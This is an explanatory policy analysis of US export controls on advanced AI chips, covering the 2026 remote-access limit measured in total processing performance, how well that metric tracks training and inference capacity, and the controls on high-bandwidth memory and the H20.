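A company can use chips it does not own by renting time on them in someone else's data centre and sending its programs and data over the internet. After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there could rent the chips to Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy them.

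The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force on 19 November 2026 is aimed at this practice. Exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

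The limit allows 758 H100s, 333 B200s or any mixture with the same total. A data centre that rents 300 H100s and 200 B200s to a Chinese company provides 11.9 million TPP, just below the limit. If all 500 chips were B200s, it would provide 18 million, and if they were all H100s, only 7.9 million. A limit on the number of chips would allow either all three of these data centres or none of them, because each has 500 chips.

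BIS says the rule covers a level of computing power that companies can use to train or run advanced "SI" models ("super intelligence", the rule's term for AI). Neither the rule's summary nor the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), explains the figure of 12 million. Unlike the limits in the Diffusion Rule, it is not a round number of H100s. It equals the total for 2,500 chips that just reach the 3A090 threshold of 4,800, which may be a coincidence.

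WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is only partly fair, because the two figures measure different things. The Diffusion Rule's 26.9 million was the total that one buyer could receive in a year, and buyers from China could not use the exception at all. The 12 million limit counts only the computing power that a data centre provides to companies from restricted countries, so an operator with 100,000 H100s and no such customers is unaffected.

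BIS also claims that an older control already covers some remote access. Since 2023 companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says this has always included data centres where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. This test uses a share and the new one an amount, so they can give different results:

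| Data centre | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Aggregate TPP (millions) | Share of the centre | Over 12 million? | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 400 | 6.3 | 40% | No | No |
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | 9.5 | 60% | No | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s | 800 | 12.7 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 H100s | 1,000 | 15.8 | 1% | Yes | No |

The share test alone would let a very large data centre rent out tens of thousands of chips, and the amount test alone would miss small data centres built for a single Chinese customer. The share test has applied since 2023. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule, since the agency had supported a bill to give it power over remote access and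 Congress has not passed it.

TPP suits remote access better than a chip count does, because the customer receives computing power and may not know which chips provide it. The operator may also move the customer's programs from one kind of chip to another. But TPP is a rate, so the limit does not depend on how long the customer uses the chips. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below 12 million TPP and gets 6.1 million chip-hours, while one that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds the limit and gets 24,000 chip-hours. A limit on the number of chips would have the same weakness.

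### Whose chips to add together

A limit on total TPP or on the number of chips must define which chips are counted together. Otherwise an operator could split its chips among several buildings, much as buyers once linked small computers to get around the limits on large ones. BIS therefore adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which share resources or workloads. If three linked centres each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies, each provides 7.9 million TPP and the total is 23.7 million. Without a shared network or common workloads, each centre would presumably stay below the limit.

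It is less clear whether an operator has to add together the computing power it provides to different customers. Holland & Knight describe the limit as covering computing power provided to "companies" from restricted countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it as access provided to or for "a company", and BIS's own introduction uses "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same data centre, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 79 million. Adding them up fits the purpose of the rule better if BIS is worried about China's total computing power, while treating them separately fits better if it is worried about a single company training a large model.

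The limit also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight explain that it applies when a data centre rents chips to, say, a Singaporean company that uses them to train models for a Chinese one. A supplier must therefore find out who its customer's customers are, and BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. If a data centre with no Chinese customers later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even for chips already installed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers must warn their buyers of this.

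The limits on total TPP exclude computing power that data centres provide for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A total in TPP measures how much computing power a customer has but not how the customer uses it.

Finally, a rule has to specify which chips count toward the total. The Diffusion Rule's allocations counted only chips in 3A090.a, so a country could have bought 100,000 chips from the lower tier, 3A090.b, without using any of its 790 million TPP. The November rule counts both tiers but presumably leaves out chips below them. If so, a data centre could rent 10,000 H20s, with a combined TPP of 23.7 million, to a Chinese company, and its aggregate TPP under the rule would be zero.

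### The case for counting chips

Chips are easy to count. They have serial numbers and appear on invoices and packing lists, and an inspector can compare the number of servers in a data centre with the paperwork. To check a TPP total, the inspector also has to identify the model and version of each chip and look up or calculate its TPP.

A TPP total also depends on a count, because a company multiplies the number of chips of each kind by their TPP, so a mistake in either figure makes the total wrong. A data centre that rents out 300 B300s provides 16.8 million TPP if the operator uses the chip's official figure of 56,000, and 10.8 million if it uses the 16-bit figure by mistake. That mistake moves the total from above the limit to below it, but doesn't affect the count of 300 chips.

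BIS itself counts chips to check whether any have gone missing. The Diffusion Rule had an exception for shipments to companies that assemble or store chips, and these shipments did not count towards any country's allocation. In return, exporters had to keep records of the number of controlled items that entered and left each facility and update them at least every six months. TPP would have been worse for this purpose, since a factory could lose seven A100s and gain one B200 with little change in its total TPP.

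Counts and totals work well together. The November rule requires monthly reports that give each product's quantity and TPP, so an auditor can check the quantity against deliveries and BIS can calculate the total.

### The 50% cap on shipments to China

Counting chips works best within a single product, where every chip has the same TPP. The January 2026 cap works this way, limiting a product's shipments to China to half the number American customers have received.

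In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security compared shipments of the product to China and Macau with shipments to American customers, which sounds like a comparison of chip numbers. But the binding regulation compares the aggregate TPP of those shipments. An applicant must also report how many units it has shipped to American customers.

For one product the two versions give the same result, because the TPP cancels out on both sides.

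A limit on the number of chips and a limit on TPP would have different effects if an exporter could pool several products. Suppose a company has sold American customers 100,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 and 300,000 with a TPP of 4,000, for a total of 2.8 billion TPP. Under a pooled limit of half the number of chips, it could send China 200,000 of the faster chips. Their total TPP would be 3.2 billion, more than its American customers received from both products. Under a pooled limit of half the TPP, it could send China at most 1.4 billion, or 87,500 of the faster chips.

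BIS seems to have ruled out pooling different chips, because it compares shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", which it identifies by their TPP, memory, links and power consumption. Measuring the cap in TPP instead of in number of chips therefore makes little difference, except perhaps as a safeguard if an exporter tries to treat two versions of a chip as one product.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the cap could allow exports of 787,000 to one million H200s, which implies that American customers have bought 1.6 million to two million. The exports would total 12.5 to 15.8 billion TPP, or 16 to 20 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like India over three years. The institute also calculates that one million H200s would give Chinese AI developers about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply in 2026.

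The cap rises only if Americans buy more of the same product, and they have mostly moved on to newer chips. According to the institute, Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all 23,000 had been H200s sold to American customers, the cap would have allowed only 11,500 more for China.

However, each product has its own cap. If AMD sold 200,000 MI325X chips in the United States, it could apply to send 100,000 to China, regardless of how many chips Nvidia had already sent there. The January rule therefore does not limit the combined TPP of the chips that China may buy.

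## How well does TPP predict training capacity?

BIS limits total computing power to restrict the AI models a buyer can train or run. A limit in TPP does this well only if the same amount of TPP gives about the same amount of training whichever chips supply it. This is roughly true for recent Nvidia chips, although the newest generation gains less speed than expected from its TPP. TPP is a much rougher guide to the number of operations in a training run, which also depends on how long the run lasts, how many bits each number has and how efficiently the software uses the chips.

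### From TPP to training operations

TPP is operations per second multiplied by bit length, so dividing it by the bit length gives operations per second. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so in 16-bit training it can do 15,824 ÷ 16 = 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS). Multiplying that rate by the duration of a training run gives the most operations the chip could do. Utilisation is the share of this maximum that a real run achieves.

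Training operations = (TPP ÷ 16) × 10¹² × seconds × utilisation

For the November 2026 limit on remote access, with a run of 90 days and a utilisation of 35%, the calculation is:

1. 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 TFLOPS, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second;
2. 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives a maximum of 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations;
3. 35% of the maximum is 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

Chips totaling 790 million TPP, the country allocation in the AI Diffusion Rule, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time. That is about a third more than the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for controlling exports of model weights.

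A utilisation of 35% is realistic for a long run. Meta reported training its 2024 language model, Llama 3.1 405B, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At 989 TFLOPS, those hours could have supplied 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so the utilisation was 35%. Utilisation varies between runs, and many developers now do much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which doubles the maximum rate on chips that have a fast 8-bit mode. The table shows how much both factors change the result over 90 days.

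| Utilisation | 12 million TPP, 16 bits | 12 million TPP, 8 bits | 790 million TPP, 16 bits | 790 million TPP, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 35% | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

The highest result for each limit is five times the lowest. A country with 790 million TPP could fall above or below the 10²⁶ threshold.

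Published utilisation figures also depend on which peak the analyst divides by. In June 2025 Nvidia reported that its GB200 chips had sustained up to 1,960 TFLOPS each while training Llama 3.1 405B. The GB200 is a faster version of the B200, with a commonly cited peak of 2,500 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 5,000 at 8 bits. Nvidia trained in 8 bits, so the chips reached 39% of their 8-bit peak, which is 78% of their 16-bit peak. Multiplying the 78% figure by the 8-bit peak would give twice the throughput Nvidia reported.

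### Recent training runs

The table shows how long clusters of 12 million and 790 million TPP would take to complete each training run, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilisation. The largest run is from 2025 because developers rarely publish how many operations they used to train their newest models.

| Model | Released | Operations | 12 million TPP | 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | 2 days |
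| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 years | 26 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 60 years | 11 months |

The research group Epoch AI estimated the Grok 4 figure. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from a rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 37 billion of 671 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

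The largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. If that has held since Grok 4, the largest runs would now take about 1.6 to 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) puts the size of Colossus 2, a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, at 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. Under the same assumptions, those chips could do about 3.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, enough for a run of that size.

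A cluster of 12 million TPP could do about 1/1,800 of that. The November limit is therefore far below what a company needs to train a leading model from scratch, but a company just under the limit could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about five months.

### Measured training speeds

MLPerf Training is a set of tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies train the same model to the same quality and report how long it took. If two systems have the same number of chips, the ratio of their times shows how much faster one chip is than the other. The tests take minutes or hours, not months, and the companies tune their software for them.

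The H100 has 3.2 times the TPP of the A100. Nvidia's *Leading MLPerf Training 2.1 with Full Stack Optimizations for AI* reported in 2022 that the H100 trained up to 2.6 times as fast as the A100 had in its latest results. By mid-2023, Nvidia had raised the figure to 3.1, close to the TPP ratio. Both figures are for the most favourable test, so the typical gain was smaller.

The next table compares newer chips. The GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000. The GB300, a faster version of the B300, reaches 15 petaflops, according to Technology Magazine's *Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra tops MLPerf AI Benchmarks*. That is a 4-bit rate, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. Nvidia advertises 35,000 trillion operations per second for 4-bit training on Rubin, its 2026 generation, which gives a TPP of 140,000.

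| Chips compared | Model | Number of chips | Times (minutes) | Measured ratio | TPP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B | 512 | 269.12 and 121.09 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| H100 and GB200 | Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 8 | 27.93 and 11.14 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| H100 and GB200 | Stable Diffusion v2 (images) | 8 | 33.97 and 12.86 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| GB200 and GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | about 48 and 31.96 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
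| GB300 and Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 | 8.03 and 4.14 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| GB200 and Rubin | Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 13.70 and 7.16 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

Nvidia published the three H100 comparisons in June 2025. For the ordinary B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, the ratio to the H100 would be 2.3. Some of the measured gains are higher than that and some are lower.

The other three rows are from the round of November 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared Rubin with the GB300 on seven tests and found that Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per chip, below the TPP ratio of 2.3 on every test. The cloud company CoreWeave compared Rubin with the GB200. The GB200 time for DeepSeek-V3 is calculated from CoreWeave's report that Rubin took 17.65 minutes and was 2.7 times as fast. The GB300 time on 256 chips is from Google, so that row compares two operators as well as two chips.

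Rubin's shortfall may shrink. Nvidia has already reported faster reruns on three of the tests with newer software, though MLCommons has not verified them.

### Where the errors come from

Memory bandwidth has not kept up with arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows about 11-fold in five years, while memory size and bandwidth grow less than 3-fold.

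Suppose one step of a training run takes 100 milliseconds, with the chip limited by its arithmetic speed for 60 of them and by its memory bandwidth for the other 40. A new chip with 3.2 times the arithmetic speed and 1.6 times the memory bandwidth would take 60 ÷ 3.2 + 40 ÷ 1.6 = 44 milliseconds. It would be 2.3 times as fast, although its TPP is 3.2 times as high.

Large clusters also lose time to communication. Engineers measure this loss as scaling efficiency, the gain in speed divided by the increase in the number of chips. Some results from MLPerf are:

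| Chip | Increase in chips | Gain in speed | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2023) | 768 to 3,584 | 4.1 times | 89% |
| Blackwell (2025) | 512 to 5,120 | 8.5 times | 85% |
| Rubin (2026) | 256 to 1,024 | 3.9 times | 97% |
| Google Ironwood (2026) | 2,048 to 8,192 | 3.0 times | 74% |
| GB300 (2026) | 1,024 to 10,240 | 5.8 times | 58% |

The Ironwood times, and the GB300 time behind the last row, come from *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The 10,240 GB300s finished in 1.38 minutes. Splitting such a short job among so many chips leaves each with little computing to do between data exchanges, so a months-long run of a larger model should lose less efficiency. Even so, aggregate TPP gives the ten-thousandth chip the same weight as the first, unlike the measure for whole computers that BIS dropped in 2006.

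A chip's TPP is its highest value at any bit length, so it can also overstate training capacity when that value comes from a short format that developers seldom train in. Until recently, almost nobody trained large models in 4 bits. Nvidia made the first 4-bit submissions to MLPerf Training in November 2025, and still used 8 bits for the last few steps to keep the model accurate. Blackwell chips do twice as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8, but Nvidia reported that switching to 4 bits made training at most 1.4 times as fast on the same GB200s.

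The 4-bit mode matters most for the GB300, whose TPP would be 40,000 without it. In tests, the GB300 trained DeepSeek-V3 1.5 times as fast as the GB200. This matches the ratio of their TPPs, but partly by coincidence. Nvidia attributes the GB300's advantage in training mainly to its larger memory and higher power budget, which TPP doesn't measure.

Software can greatly change a chip's training speed without changing its TPP. Nvidia raised the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 by 27% in three months, from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOPS per chip, by overlapping communication with calculation and reducing CPU delays, among other changes. Over a longer period, better software made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as in its first MLPerf results. In 2022, the H100 was therefore up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 in its first results, but only up to 2.6 times as fast as the A100 in its latest.

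Gains like these also mean that the same TPP can be worth less on chips with less mature software.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei makes the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's data-centre chips. Its Ascend 910C does roughly 750 to 800 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 12,000 or slightly more, about three quarters of the H100's. None of the MLPerf results above is for an Ascend chip, so evidence of how it performs in practice comes mainly from Huawei and Chinese AI developers.

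In early 2025, DeepSeek researchers reportedly found that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in inference, not training. On that figure, the 910C delivered about 20% less inference performance per unit of TPP than the H100.

Huawei researchers reported in May 2025 that they had reached 30% utilisation when training Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model has 718 billion weights and a design like that of DeepSeek-V3. The rule of thumb gives a utilisation of 35% for DeepSeek-V3's training on Nvidia's H800s. If the two calculations are comparable, a Huawei cluster would do about 14% less training than an H800 cluster with the same TPP.

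That gap is small, but Huawei's engineers know their own chips better than anyone else. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but had not managed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. TPP does not measure whether a cluster can finish a training run.

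The 910C also lacks an 8-bit floating-point mode, which Huawei planned to add in its next generation. The H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and developers can use that extra speed if they train in 8 bits. On the 910C, they would have to stay at 16 bits. TPP uses only a chip's highest result, so it can rate two chips as equal even if only one of them has a fast 8-bit training format.

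### What DeepSeek-V3 shows

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for V3, which make it possible to check TPP against a full training run. When the company released the model in December 2024, many commentators took it as proof that the US controls had failed.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours, including 2.664 million for the main training. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

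The cluster had an aggregate TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the current limit on remote access. Over the 54 days of the main training, it could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations at 16 bits. The estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 implies a utilisation of 35%, the same as Meta achieved with H100s. Nvidia's figures for V3 on the GB300 imply about 260 billion operations per token rather than 222 billion, which would raise DeepSeek's utilisation to about 41%.

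To get this result, DeepSeek worked around the H800's slower links by reserving 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication between chips. It also did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, and achieved only about 17 to 20% of the chips' peak 8-bit performance.

V3 is weak evidence against TPP, because the H800 has the same TPP as the H100 and came under the controls when BIS adopted TPP in 2023. V3 is also a poor guide to the computing power DeepSeek needed overall, since the company said its figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H20s.

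In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that it had turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 with 512 H800s, for about $294,000. That figure covers only the extra training, not the training of V3. DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory experiments.

In June 2026 MLCommons made V3 one of its training tests, which allows a direct comparison between the H800 and newer chips. Nvidia reported 6,338 tokens per second for each GB300. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours, or 1,543 tokens per second for each H800. The GB300 was 4.1 times as fast and has 3.8 times the TPP. Some of the gain came from two years of software improvements, and DeepSeek's average includes any interruptions during its training run.

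### Better software and better algorithms

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that developers can get around TPP limits with more efficient training software. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, which were legal to sell to China at the time. The techniques included 16-bit arithmetic, splitting the model's weights among many chips and letting chips read one another's memory directly.

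Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights for each token, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At a utilisation of 35%, 10,000 H20s would need about seven weeks, as would about 1,500 H100s, which have the same aggregate TPP. Tencent may have used clever software, but the training run can be explained without assuming that it did better than TPP predicts. Tencent could do the same training on weaker chips by using more of them, which weakens a limit on the TPP of each chip but not a limit on total TPP.

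American developers can also use the techniques that Gupta and colleagues describe. These techniques let everyone get more training from each unit of TPP, but they probably have much less effect on how chips rank against each other.

Algorithmic progress is a more serious limit. Sastry and colleagues list it among the problems for any policy that relies on computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years from now a cluster of 12 million TPP could train a model that would need eight times as many operations today, about 1.6 × 10²⁵ instead of 2.0 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, for example, generally matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B in DeepSeek's own tests, although Meta had trained Llama five months earlier with more than ten times as many operations.

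Any measure of hardware has this limitation. Even if BIS measured chips by their MLPerf times, the same cluster would train better models every year as training methods improve.

### Sorting chips and forecasting models

A defender of TPP can reply that BIS designed it to sort chips, and that nobody should expect it to forecast models. Aarne and Petrie (2025) take a similar view of technical thresholds in general in *Part III*, a report on building safeguards into AI chips. They call such thresholds always imperfect but still feasible.

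TPP ranks chips well by training speed when the differences between them are large. The A100, H100, GB200, GB300 and Rubin rank in the same order by TPP as by training speed. When chips have similar TPPs, TPP can get the order wrong. Google's Ironwood has a peak of about 4,614 TFLOPS at 8 bits and so a TPP of about 36,900, 8% less than the GB200's. On DeepSeek-V3, 2,048 Ironwoods took 5.03 minutes, or about 10,300 chip-minutes, while 256 GB200s took about 12,200 chip-minutes. Ironwood was nearly 20% faster per chip, even though it ran in a cluster eight times as large.

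An error of that size would matter for a chip near a threshold, where the order of chips by TPP decides whether an exporter needs a licence. Of the chips with MLPerf results above, only the A100, with a TPP of 4,992, is close to a threshold. Those results compare it only with the H100, which has more than three times its TPP.

The reply is also weaker than it was in 2023, because BIS now uses TPP to measure totals across many chips. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that the Diffusion Rule was meant to keep large clusters of advanced chips in low-risk places. BIS set the rule's allocations by forecasting what the largest models would require. For that purpose, 12 million TPP of one chip should provide about as much training capacity as 12 million TPP of another. The next table tests this by comparing how long 12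 million TPP of each chip would take to train on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. The Rubin speed is estimated from its MLPerf advantage over the GB300.

| Chip | TPP | Chips within 12 million | Tokens per second per chip | Days to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,824 | 758 | 1,543 | 146 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 6,338 | 135 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | about 12,300 | 164 |
| Rubin, at its inference rate | 200,000 | 60 | about 12,300 | 232 |

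The first three results are within about 20% of one another, although the chips differ ninefold in TPP. A limit of 200 chips of any kind would have allowed eight times as much training on Rubins as on H800s.

The last row uses the 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second that Nvidia advertises for Rubin in inference, a rate that relies on compressing data. BIS's notes rule out sparse rates but do not mention compression. If the higher rate counts, a customer who wants Rubins for training gets about 30% fewer under the limit, even though each chip trains no faster.

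## Why did regulators add memory bandwidth?

TPP measures only arithmetic, but a chip generating text often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Nvidia's H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, yet it can generate some text faster because its memory is faster. BIS restricted sales of fast memory to China in December 2024, and the US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025. In January 2026 BIS set a limit on memory bandwidth alongside one on TPP.

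### Why writing text depends on memory

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt. The chip has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process all the tokens together and use each weight it fetches from memory thousands of times. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to:

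1. fetch the model's weights from memory and multiply them by the numbers for the latest token;
2. fetch the stored context, a set of numbers that the model saved for each earlier token so that it would not have to calculate them again;
3. pick the next token and add its numbers to the stored context.

Engineers call the stored context the key-value cache. It grows with every token, so the chip has to fetch more data as a conversation gets longer.

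A hypothetical model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits (one byte) each takes up 70 gigabytes of memory. If it stores 160 kilobytes of context per token, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up another 1.6 gigabytes. To write one more token, the chip fetches all 71.6 gigabytes and does about 140 billion operations, not counting the smaller amount of arithmetic on the stored context. The table compares the H100 and the H20 on this task, using memory figures from Somala's *Ban the H20*.

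| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,400 | 4,000 |
| Peak 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Time to fetch the data for one token | 21.1 ms | 17.9 ms |
| Time to do the arithmetic | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |

The H20 generates about 56 tokens per second and the H100 about 47, although the H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast. The faster arithmetic makes little difference because both chips spend almost all their time fetching data from memory.

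The H20 is slower than the H100 at reading the prompt. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 1,400 trillion operations, which the H100 could do in 0.7 seconds and the H20 in 4.7. For a single user, the H20 would finish the whole request first only if the output were longer than about 1,300 tokens. Reasoning models often exceed that length because they write out long chains of working before they answer.

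When a chip serves many users at once, they can share one copy of the model's weights, but the chip has to store and fetch each user's context separately. In the example, the weights leave room for 6 conversations on the H100 and 16 on the H20. The H20's advantage is this large partly because the model almost fills a single H100, whereas operators often spread large models over several chips.

Better software can shrink the stored context. Somala reports that a technique from DeepSeek, multi-head latent attention, cuts it by more than 90%. With a 90% cut, the H100 could hold 62 conversations and the H20 could hold 162. Memory would still limit the H100's speed, but the H20 would now be limited by its arithmetic units.

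| Tokens per second, all users together | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 47 | 56 |
| As many conversations as fit | 256 | 669 |
| As many as fit, with 90% less stored context | 2,640 | 2,110 |

These are upper limits because they assume both chips reach their peak rates. The two chips switch order in the last row, although the hardware stays the same. Somala expects long conversations to remain limited by memory even with DeepSeek's technique, while short and medium ones increasingly depend on arithmetic.

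### Estimates and tests

The best-known comparison of the H20 and the H100 is an estimate that SemiAnalysis made in November 2023, before Nvidia had begun to sell the H20. It calculated that the H20 would be about 20% faster at inference. The Institute for Progress repeats this figure without qualification in *The H20 Problem*. Somala more carefully describes it as a 20% higher peak speed, with a 25% shorter wait between tokens when the chip serves few users. The 20% is close to the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, as one would expect if memory were the only limit on speed. The figure does not apply to processing long prompts.

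The H200 allows a cleaner test because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and therefore the same TPP, but larger and faster memory, with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. In 2024 Nvidia reported that the H200 ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights up to 45% faster than the H100 in MLPerf's inference tests. Better cooling accounted for up to 14% of the gain and memory for most of the rest.

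Somala also estimates that chips use only about 10% of their peak arithmetic when they generate tokens, compared with 30 to 50% in training. TPP is therefore a worse guide to inference than to training. Chip designers can exploit this difference, as Nvidia did with the H20, whose TPP and performance density kept it outside both tiers of 3A090.

### The control on high-bandwidth memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled memory as a separate product. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies placed beside the processor, and almost all AI chips for data centres use it. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS explained that processors cannot reach their full capability unless memory keeps pace with them. It also said that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, so a control would slow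 China's attempts to make its own AI chips. BIS could not use TPP to control HBM because a memory stack does little or no arithmetic.

The new entry, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2. This density is the bandwidth of the stack or package, in GB/s, divided by its area in square millimetres. A typical stack of HBM3, the kind in the H100, delivers about 819 GB/s from about 110 mm², a density of 7.4. A GDDR6 chip, the memory in many gaming cards, delivers about 64 GB/s from a package of about 168 mm², a density of 0.4. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

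BIS chose density for much the same reason it had for processors, to keep chipmakers from avoiding the control by using more, smaller stacks.

Since 31 December 2024, exporters have needed a licence to send this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. By default, BIS refuses if the buyer or its parent company is based in one of those places. A licence exception lets American and allied companies send their own HBM to certain packaging plants there, but only if its bandwidth density is below 3.3. An older HBM2 stack, at about 2.8, would qualify.

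3A090.c does not cover memory that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor, if the main function of the package is processing. BIS reasoned that the controls on the finished chip were enough. Hardly any such controls applied to the H20, so Nvidia could sell it to Chinese companies with 96 gigabytes of HBM inside, although BIS would have refused them the same memory on its own.

The control also came late. According to the Institute for Progress, news of the plan leaked nearly six months in advance, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of HBM.

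### The H20 licence requirement

By April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. The Institute for Progress estimated that this was about 1.3 million chips and argued that the sale would probably break the existing ban on supplying chips for supercomputers in China. It calculated that 2,700 H20s reach the ban's threshold of 200 petaflops at 32 bits and fit easily within its volume limit. The buyers would have had to divide their chips among nearly 500 clusters to keep each one below the threshold.

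The limit of 2,700 chips is based on the H20's rate in TF32, which is not true 32-bit arithmetic. At its ordinary 32-bit rate of 44 trillion operations per second, the limit would be about 4,500 chips. The buyers would still have needed almost 300 clusters, so the conclusion hardly changes.

On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government restricted the chip because of its bandwidth, not its computing power. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", and that the government was worried about supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) reports that AMD's MI308 was also restricted.

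Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April. It then took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

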